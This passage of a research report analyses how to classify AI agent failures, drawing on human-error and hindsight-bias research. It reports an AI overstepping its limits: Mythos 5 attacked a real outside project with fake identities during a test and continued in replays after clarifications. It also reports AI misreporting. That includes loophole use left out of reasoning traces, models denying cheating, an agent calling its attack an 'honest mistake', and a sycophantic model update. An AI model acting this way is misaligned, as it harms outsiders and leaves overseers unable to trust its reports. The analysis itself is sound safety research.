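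Finding the first error in a run remains especially hard. Wang and colleagues built a similar tool, which follows each claim an agent makes and checks whether the log supports it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tool located the first error in 24.1% of runs, compared with 11.3% for the model alone. On the harder runs, it located the first error in 12%. All the models in these tests are well behind today's best, which may do considerably better.

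Some of the low scores reflect disagreement about the right answer. Who&When usually marks the first mistake in a run, while AgentScope marks the one that most damaged the result. Bi and colleagues found that many of GPT-5.1's supposed misses pointed to a later step in the same chain of errors. Different models can also disagree about the same failure. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three models assigned different labels despite receiving the same final answers and definitions, though none of them saw the logs.

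Kong and colleagues created the failures themselves so that they would know the correct label for each. They took successful runs, made an agent exhibit one of MAST's fourteen failure modes, and kept the runs that then failed. This gave them 9,533 labelled runs, which they used to train models that matched or beat some much larger ones.

Kong and colleagues' method could also produce labels for human-error types, though they didn't use it that way. They caused failures either by altering what the agent read before it acted or by replacing its output afterwards. Removing an instruction from the input imitates a lapse, and changing a correct command after the agent has chosen it imitates a slip. They chose between the two techniques at random and gave the results the same MAST labels, so those labels don't train a model to tell the two apart.

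## Can an agent's intention be recovered after the fact?

A coder can classify a failure as a slip only if they know that the agent had planned something else. The log normally shows the command but may not show the plan. Accident investigators have the same problem with people.

### How well coders agree about people

HFACS, a scheme for coding aviation accidents, has four levels. The lowest contains the unsafe act, such as descending below a safe altitude. Above it are conditions, such as tiredness, that made the act more likely, then poor supervision, and finally the organisation's decisions. HFACS divides unsafe acts into skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors and violations. Skill-based errors are roughly Reason's slips and lapses, and decision errors are roughly his mistakes, so a coder choosing between them needs to know what the pilot was trying to do.

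Coders can often agree on how to classify an error. In *Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2001), Wiegmann and Shappell reported a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.71 between the pilots who did the coding. But the pilots coded only causes that official investigators had already identified. If an investigator writes that a captain "inadvertently" moved a lever, two coders will probably both call it a skill-based error, but the investigator has already decided what the captain intended.

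*Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system* (Olsen and Shorrock, 2010) reports much less success with a version adapted for the Australian Defence Force, tested at an air traffic control unit. Agreement between coders was low for both the detailed categories and the broad ones. Four coders checked over many months were also inconsistent with their own earlier coding. The study covered only one unit and one adaptation, and the review by Cohen and colleagues found acceptable agreement in most of its 14 papers. Still, using the scheme evidently isn't enough to ensure that coders agree.

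A finished piece of work can reveal even less about intention than an accident report. If a spreadsheet multiplies prices by 1.02 in a country where the sales tax is 20%, the formula doesn't show why its builder got it wrong. She may have meant to type 1.20, which would be a slip. Or she may have thought that multiplying by 1.02 adds 20%, or reused a formula from a country with a 2% tax, and either would be a mistake.

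Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, notes that Rasmussen's levels came from watching experienced electricians look for faults. In *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2008) asks how anyone could tell from a finished file whether its builder was applying a rule or reasoning from general knowledge. Normally a coder would have to hear the person think aloud. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) extends the objection to slips, lapses and mistakes. He doesn't rule out applying these types to finished spreadsheets, but he wants evidence that coders can do it reliably, and he considers a taxonomy a failure if different people can't apply it consistently.

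Finished work also gives a misleading picture of which errors people made along the way. Panko reports that students in Allwood's think-aloud experiment made 327 errors. Six in ten were errors of execution, but the students caught most of these, so they made up only 29% of the errors left at the end. Skipped steps were 9% of the errors made but 29% of those left, because the students noticed none of them.

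An agent's log is better evidence than a spreadsheet in both respects. It preserves errors the agent later corrected, and it may include a reasoning trace, which resembles the spoken commentary that Panko thinks a coder needs.

### What reasoning traces leave out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's reasoning trace mentions what influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and an accurate trace should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

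They also trained a model in six settings where it could get full reward for a wrong answer by using a loophole. It learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

These models are far behind today's best. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but an agent with a long task usually has to write down at least part of its plan to keep track of it. Traces seem to be better evidence of what a model decided than of why it decided it. In Wang's poker experiment, actions contradicted a clearly labelled decision less than 2% of the time, although the decision often didn't follow from the reasoning before it.

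*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from long tasks. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied simulated runs in which agents attacked the software project of someone unconnected to their task. The researchers had the full reasoning traces. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the traces from runs with an attack mentioned harm to real people or systems. Yet most of the models consistently said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person.

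This result is harder to interpret than the experiment with hints. There, the researchers knew that the hint had affected the answer, so they could tell that the trace was incomplete. Here, the trace doesn't mention harm, and the agent may have considered the harm without writing about it or may never have considered it at all. The first would suggest a violation, and the second would fit Merton's immediacy of interest.

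### Why an apology is weak evidence

When an agent has done damage, the user often asks it why. The agent that deleted PocketOS's volume said it had guessed, Replit's agent said it had panicked, and the one that deleted a Windows profile folder said, "Sorry, typo." Each answer is new text, though it sounds like a memory. The program adds the user's question to the end of the context window, and the model generates a reply that fits everything in that window.

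The model can read its earlier command in the log, as an investigator can, though it may have less of the history if compaction has removed part of it. Processing the old text again recreates some of the internal activity behind the command, so an accurate explanation is possible. But the model can also write a plausible explanation without drawing on that activity, and the user can't tell whether it has done so.

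The question can also influence the answer. A customer who asks "Why did you ignore my instruction?" implies that the agent knew the instruction and broke it. An agent that then apologizes for ignoring the instruction may only be agreeing with an angry customer.

Agents may also deny things they did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. An investigator therefore can't just discount confessions on the assumption that agents confess too readily.

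An apology is still useful as a source of claims to check. If an agent says it typed the wrong name, the investigator can look for the right name in its earlier plan. Asking several fresh copies of the agent the same question may also help. If their reasons differ, at most one is right, but agreement is only weak support for the shared reason because the copies have the same tendencies.

### Running the agent again

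Investigators can come much closer to repeating the original event with an agent than with a person. They can't return a doctor to the moment before she wrote a prescription and erase her memory of what followed. They can put other doctors in a similar situation, but those doctors have different habits and may know they are being tested. In a replay of an agent's failure, investigators restore its context window, files and settings as they were before the failure and let the same version of the model continue, usually with simulated tools so that it can't do more damage. They repeat this many times because the model's output is partly random.

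Suppose the imaginary company whose agent emptied the live database replays the task 20 times from the moment the agent received the request. If the agent deletes the live database in 19 replays, something in the situation, such as the mislabelled settings file, probably leads it to the same bad plan each time, which suggests the original failure was a mistake. If it deletes the database only once, the original failure was more likely a slip, an occasional departure from a plan that the agent usually carries out correctly.

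Twenty replays give only a rough estimate of how often the agent would fail:

| Deletions in 20 replays | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 95% | About 75% to 99.9% |
| 1 | 5% | About 0.1% to 25% |

The upper limit in the second row is 25% because, at any higher true rate, 20 replays would produce one deletion or none less than 2.5% of the time. The two intervals don't overlap, so 20 replays are enough to distinguish a very frequent failure from a rare one, but not a rate of 5% from one of 20%.

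Even an exact rate wouldn't identify the type of error, because plans also vary between runs. In one run out of 20, the agent might decide to clear every database with "trial" in its name and carry out that decision perfectly, which would be a rare mistake. Slips can also be frequent, as when models keep using a tool's old name after developers have merged it into another tool. To find the type, investigators have to read each replay and compare the command with the plan.

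The result also depends on where the replay starts. Once the log contains a plan to clear every database with "trial" in its name, most replays from that point will follow the plan, even if the agent would rarely have come up with it. Investigators could replay from before and after the plan appears. If the deletion occurs in one of 20 replays from the earlier point and 19 of 20 from the later one, the agent formed an unusual plan and followed it, so the error is classed as a mistake. A slip would normally be rare from both points.

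The original state may no longer exist. The company may have corrected the settings file before anyone saved a copy, or the developer may have withdrawn that version of the model. The records that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have would help reconstruct the original state, but the reconstruction can still lack the detail that caused the failure.

Agents can also notice that a replay isn't real. In a related set of simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so the researchers left the model out of their main replay findings. If later models notice as often, investigators will learn less from replay about what those models do in real use.

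### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing whether agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs.

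In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the test and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The code was never accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

A coder can call this a violation only after identifying the rule that the agent broke. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. It had thought such instructions might be unnecessary for models already trained by their developers to behave well. The rule would therefore have to be the general one that an agent should attack only targets included in its task.

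XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in ten other Mythos 5 runs, AISI had mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In seven of the ten, the agent tried to attack that network anyway. This looks more like a violation, because the instructions explicitly prohibited it. But the agent could also have concluded, correctly, that the prohibition was a mistake.

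Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct in the most serious run "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum adds that Anthropic considered it about as serious as an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, though this time the agent had tried the permitted methods first. The earlier incident was one of four in which, according to Anthropic, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet.

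The fake identities show that Mythos 5 meant to deceive the maintainer, but not whether it knew the maintainer was a real outsider. An exercise in breaking into networks might include simulated employees for the agent to deceive, and Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". If it believed the maintainer was simulated, its plan rested on a false belief, and the attack was a mistake.

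The agent's own explanations do not help establish its intention, because its apology was part of the attack. XenoSpectrum reports that when a reviewer objected to the code, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again.

### Separating a violation from a mistake

Järviniemi and colleagues used replays to test whether the false belief explained the attack. They started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and summarized the earlier history. They removed language that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, using a simulator with no internet access. In a further test,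 they kept all 16 clarifications and added a section with instructions not to attack.

The predictions in this table are the author's, and the results come from the replays.

| Added to the summary | If the cause was a false belief | If it was a knowing violation | Mythos 5 continued the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 clarifications about the maintainer and the internet | The attack should stop | The attack may continue | In all 25 replays |
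| The same, with an instruction not to attack | The attack should stop | The attack may continue | In 3 of 25 replays |

The first result is strong evidence against a simple mistake of fact. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked separately, that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking just as often.

The second result counts against the idea that the agent was determined to attack regardless of the rules. It may have treated anything the testers hadn't prohibited as allowed, which would be a rule-based mistake about the limits of its task. Or it may have known the limits and exploited the missing prohibition. The same problem arose with the agents that cheated on contradictory programming tests.

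Even the three remaining attacks aren't clear violations, because the summary now contradicted itself, and the agent's reasoning in one of these replays discussed the contradiction. The researchers also note that developers would usually put such a prohibition in the standing instructions or the user's request, not in a summary. They tested it only together with the 16 clarifications, so the result doesn't show the prohibition's effect by itself.

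Järviniemi and colleagues favour a third explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. They think Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task acceptably. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often answered that he must be simulated, and they identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers to this question. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's responses, was that the testers must have planted the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as bait. But many ordinary developers keep such files. Another, circular argument was that the test had to be solvable, so its designers must have intended this target.

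All the invalid arguments observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he was real, so a model arguing for the truth had good evidence to use and less need of bad arguments. The comparison between models is more convincing. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

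Motivated reasoning doesn't fit clearly into any of Reason's types. The agent departs from a rule, as in a violation, but has first persuaded itself that the rule doesn't apply, as in a mistake. Reason's closest category is the misvention, in which someone wrongly judges it safe to break a good rule, but that doesn't record why the judgement was wrong. Merton's category of error covers motivated reasoning because it includes wish-fulfilment. Training could bias an agent's reasoning in a similar way even if the agent has no wishes. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded false conclusions when they helped to complete tasks, but describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lack information about how the developers trained the models.

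A correct answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the agent had the harm in mind while it was attacking. The question draws attention to the harm, and a person absorbed in a task might also answer correctly if interrupted and asked. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

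Replays also can't establish what an agent knew in the original run by showing what it would have done with more information. If a hunter shoots at what he takes for a deer and kills a man, evidence that he would have fired even if he had known it was a man would be alarming, but it wouldn't show that he knew. Mythos 5's replays show that it would have continued after the facts were clarified. In the original incident, it didn't have those clarifications, and its record described real people as simulated.

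A knowing violation would be easier to establish if the agent had stated the rule, accepted that it applied to this target, and then broken it. Attempts to hide the act from its principal would also help, because an agent that believes it is following the exercise has no reason to conceal its actions from the people running it. Deceiving a target would be weaker evidence, since the exercise might require it.

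An agent's reasons for holding back are also informative. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, more than any other model. When it didn't try, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. Opus 5 tried in 1% of runs, and when it didn't, its reasoning was mostly about the limits of the task or the harm. Stopping only because of a practical obstacle is no evidence that an agent recognised a rule.

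Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved better because they recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the scenarios were testing whether they behave as intended.

The author would code the most serious act as a rule-based mistake, but with low confidence, and violation is a close second. This coding assumes that Mythos 5 believed its statements about "personas", and a coder who thinks it never did should choose violation. There is less doubt about the remedies. In the replays, correcting the facts had no effect, while an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks but not all. The limits on internet access that AISI has since begun to introduce are therefore the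 safer protection, and they work whether or not the agent knows that its target is real.

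## Who could have foreseen the consequence?

Before choosing between Merton's sources, a coder has to know whether the action caused the consequence and what the actor was trying to do. Merton raises both as methodological problems early in the 1936 paper.

### Cause and purpose

The first difficulty is imputation, or deciding how far a consequence is due to an action. Merton asks how much of a then-recent rise in American business activity came from government measures, and how much of the spread of organised crime came from Prohibition. These questions are hard to answer because much else changed in those years, and nobody could observe the same years without the policy.

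It is sometimes easy to tell whether an agent's action caused a harm. If a delete command runs and the database is empty a second later, the cause is clear. It is harder to tell when the harm depends on what other people do. For example, a customer who cancels a week after an agent gives them the wrong delivery date may have been about to cancel anyway.

The second difficulty is finding the real purpose of an action, because people rationalise. Merton's example is a horseman who is thrown from his horse and declares that he was "simply dismounting". If we believe him, there was no unanticipated consequence to explain. An agent whose script deleted too much could similarly report that it had cleared out unused files, although agents that do damage tend to apologise.

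Merton thinks people can exaggerate this problem. Organised groups usually have to state their goals and procedures, even if the statements aren't always true. His final test, taken from Weber, is whether the act and its supposed purpose make sense together, given what we know of the actor and the situation. The horseman's supposed purpose fails this test because riders don't normally choose to dismount that way.

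The test is harder to use on an agent because coders know how riders behave but may know little about a particular model, and the model's own explanation is weak evidence. The act and the situation are better places to start. For example, deleting a home folder makes no sense as part of tidying a project, which was the main reason to suspect a slip in the Mac case. Coders can learn about the actor by watching the same model do similar tasks many times.

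### When "ignorance" explains nothing

In a footnote, Merton criticises writers who attribute every unanticipated consequence to ignorance. He says they either exaggerate one factor among several or state a tautology, that we would have foreseen what happened if we had known enough. That claim can't be false, because "enough" just means "enough to foresee it".

"The agent lacked sufficient context" is the same tautology in an incident report. It becomes an explanation only if an investigator names a particular fact, shows that the agent lacked it using evidence other than the failure itself, and shows that the agent would have acted differently with it. Telling Mythos 5 in replays that the maintainer was real didn't stop the attack, so ignorance of that fact fails the last test. Ignorance is a better explanation for the agents that lost an email instruction in compaction, because they deleted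 much less email once the experimenters restated the instruction.

This report's coding of incidents is weak by this standard. It classifies five of the six as ignorance. The agent lacked a relevant fact in each of those five, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether it would have acted differently if given that fact.

### Four states of knowledge

"The agent didn't know" can describe at least four states. The table applies them to the imaginary company whose agent emptied the live database. The author devised the scheme and chose the sources.

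| State of the fact | Example | Evidence | Merton's source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Nowhere available** | Only an employee on holiday knew that "test" pointed to the live database | Files, tools and permissions as they stood that day | Ignorance, or chance |
| **One query away** | Listing the newest records would have shown that morning's orders | The tools the agent could use, and what the query would have returned | Ignorance if it had no reason to look, otherwise Merton's error |
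| **In the context window but unused** | The user's first message named the live database | The exact text sent to the model just before the command | Merton's error or immediacy of interest |
| **The model could state it when asked** | The address contained "prd", which the model can explain usually means the live system | Answers from fresh copies restored to the moment before the command | Merton's error or immediacy of interest |

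The last row is for facts that a model learned in training or could work out. It excludes facts in the context window, which the model can normally repeat too. An instruction lost in compaction belongs in one of the first two rows, depending on whether the agent could open the stored history.

Ezell and colleagues give an example that resembles the fourth state. Some models that refuse a malicious request in plain language will comply when someone writes it in base-64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Such a model can evidently recognise the plain request as harmful, but it doesn't apply that ability to the encoded version.

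In the third and fourth states, "ignorance" does not explain the failure, because the agent had the fact in some usable form. To choose between Merton's categories of error and immediacy of interest, investigators could replay the task without the deadline or pressing goal. If the agent then uses the fact, immediacy of interest becomes more plausible.

The fourth state needs careful questioning. "What will this command change?" is a reasonable test. "Isn't that the live database?" supplies the answer.

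### Judging foresight after the loss

Coders usually know about the damage before they open the log, and this can distort their view of what the agent should have expected, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Research on it began with a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). Fischhoff gave people 150-word descriptions of real events with four possible outcomes each. He told only some of them which outcome had supposedly happened, then asked everyone to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

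One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while people told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons in the experiment, people gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This roughly doubled the odds they gave the outcome, and the effect was largest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

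Being told an outcome also changed which facts people thought were important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. One group told of a British victory rated this fact's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. Similarly, a coder who knows that an agent emptied the live database may find a stray "prd" on line 900 of the log glaring, even though it was one of thousands of details at the time.

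Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome, the average difference was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess how other students who hadn't known the outcome had answered, which is close to a coder's job, the difference was 8.7 points.

The bias can change a verdict as well as an estimate. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, had 76 Stanford students consider whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter in case of a flood. Some heard the question at a planning hearing, and others at a mock trial after the city had decided against it and a flood had damaged a bakery. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the planning group thought the city should hire someone, while 56.9% of the trial group thought it should have. Telling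 some of the trial group to beware of hindsight and imagine other outcomes made no significant difference.

Hindsight bias also affects professional judges. A study quoted in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found that judges who knew of the harm believed they would have foreseen it to a much greater extent than judges who didn't know actually did. The judges who knew were also more likely to find negligence.

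Later results are more mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two failed ones. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable once they had happened, but their memories of their own forecasts still shifted towards those outcomes. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who judged an outcome with hindsight instructions lowered their average estimate from 58.85% to 49.22% when they then got foresight instructions. So the bias isn't universal and people can sometimes correct for it, but it would be rash to assume that a coder has.

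Raising the estimate after learning the outcome isn't always a mistake, either. Fischhoff imagines someone who has seen four identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas. If the Gurkhas also win the fifth war, that is a good reason to raise the estimate of their chances from 50% towards 60%. But the agent didn't know the outcome when it acted, so the outcome can't count towards what the agent should have foreseen.

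The safest precaution is to keep the outcome from the coder. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to have juries judge negligence without knowing what happened, but point out that jurors would still infer an accident from the fact that there was a trial. An investigator could avoid this problem by cutting the agent's log just before the command that caused the loss, mixing it with similar logs from tasks that ended well, and asking coders what might go wrong in each. If coders mention the loss no more often for the failed task than for the others, a verdict that the agent should have foreseen it is probably due partly to hindsight.

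Sometimes the exact probability hardly matters. Kamin and Rachlinski based their case on a rule from the American judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose a query that lists a database's newest records costs a cent and losing the orders would cost $100,000. The query is worth making if the chance of a loss is above one in ten million, so a coder who estimates double the true chance will normally still reach the right verdict. But in hindsight the coder also knows which query would have helped. If 200 other checks looked just as sensible beforehand, the coder should count the $2 cost of them all, which raises the threshold to about one in 50,000. That is still low, but the checks also take time, and Merton accepted that an actor can't look into everything.

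### Whose action is it?

So far, the actor has been the agent, but people also act on purpose before an agent does anything. The developer trains the model and decides when to release it. The deployer, the organisation that offers the agent to users, connects it to tools and decides which actions need approval. The principal gives the agent a task and often a password. Sometimes one company fills several of these roles.

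These acts can all have the same consequence, but each actor may have foreseen something different. At the imaginary company, an engineer may have put the live database's password in the settings file to save time, aware of the risk. In that case, the engineer foresaw and accepted the loss, so for the engineer it falls outside Merton's list, but the agent that trusted the file didn't anticipate it. The label "ignorance" is therefore incomplete unless the coder also records whose ignorance it was.

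The evidence also differs, because an agent's log contains little information about why its developer released it. To learn that, investigators need what Ezell and colleagues call change logs, which record the data, feedback and training methods behind each new version. They also need to know what the people who approved the release had read and expected.

### The sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The decision to release the update is unusually well documented, although ChatGPT was a chatbot here rather than an agent in the sense used in this report.

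OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, scores that make some kinds of response more likely. The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

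Harmless changes can add up in this way even if they don't interact. Suppose users start to object when a model scores above 10 on a flattery scale, and the old model scores 3. Three changes that each add 3 points would look fine one at a time, since each would raise the score only to 6, but together they would raise it to 12.

This doesn't fully explain the release, because OpenAI also tested the combined model. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Monday the company was withdrawing the new version.

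OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. A researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

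Both accounts were given after the failure. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union and later tried to recall their predictions. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Employees could similarly remember vague unease as a clear warning, and a company has reasons to remember a warning as less clear than it was. The dated messages in the Slack channel would be better evidence than either account.

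Imputation is difficult here as well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was live for about five days, so it can't have been the main cause of crises that lasted for months. OpenAI replaced it with the version from late March, which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also seems to have considered too sycophantic. The flattery itself and the complaints that followed are the consequences that can most safely be imputed to the April decision.

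The release would count as a mistake under Reason's scheme, because OpenAI did what it planned and the plan was bad. The mistake was probably rule-based, since the company relied on a familiar rule that good test results justify a launch (medium confidence). The best fits from Merton's list are error, because OpenAI trusted a procedure that didn't measure the relevant behaviour, and immediacy of interest (medium confidence for both). *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that how often users came back had become an important measure of success.

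Ignorance fits less well. OpenAI did not know how sycophantic the model was, but it could have found out by building a test like Anthropic's, and some of its own testers had noticed a problem. If the company as a whole were an agent, its failure would fall somewhere between missing a fact that was one query away and not using a fact already in its context window.

### Does Merton's list suit human decisions better?

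The case suggests that Merton's list works better for the people behind an AI system than for an agent's own steps. No failures in the recoded agent logs fell under immediacy of interest, but the category has a clear meaning in this case, because a company can have a commercial interest in what users like this week and a process that leaves little room for other concerns. Merton expected formally organised action to be easier to study.

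Merton's labels also match the remedies more closely here than they did for the agent incidents. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, which addresses the error. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good, which is a sensible defence against an interest in immediate results. The label "rule-based mistake" would also point to a better launch rule, but it wouldn't explain why the company gave users' approval so much weight.

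The best objection is that an organisation is made up of many people, and in a large company somebody has nearly always predicted the trouble. The better the company's records, the more often an investigator will find that the consequence was foreseen and so doesn't belong on Merton's list. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger had tested OpenAI's technology years before the update and found that it sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

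A coder can answer this by classifying the decision of the people who approved the launch, and treating a colleague's warning as information they had or could have had. The April release stays on the list if they expected a slightly odd tone at worst. It comes off if they expected serious sycophancy and thought the increase in use was worth it, even if the reaction surprised them. The public accounts don't show which they expected.

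An agent's decision can sometimes be rerun, so foresight may be easier to test in an agent than in a committee. But the causes on Merton's list are easier to identify in human decisions. Outsiders can document a company's routines, commercial interests and professed values separately from the failure, while an agent's interests usually have to be inferred from the same behaviour they are supposed to explain.
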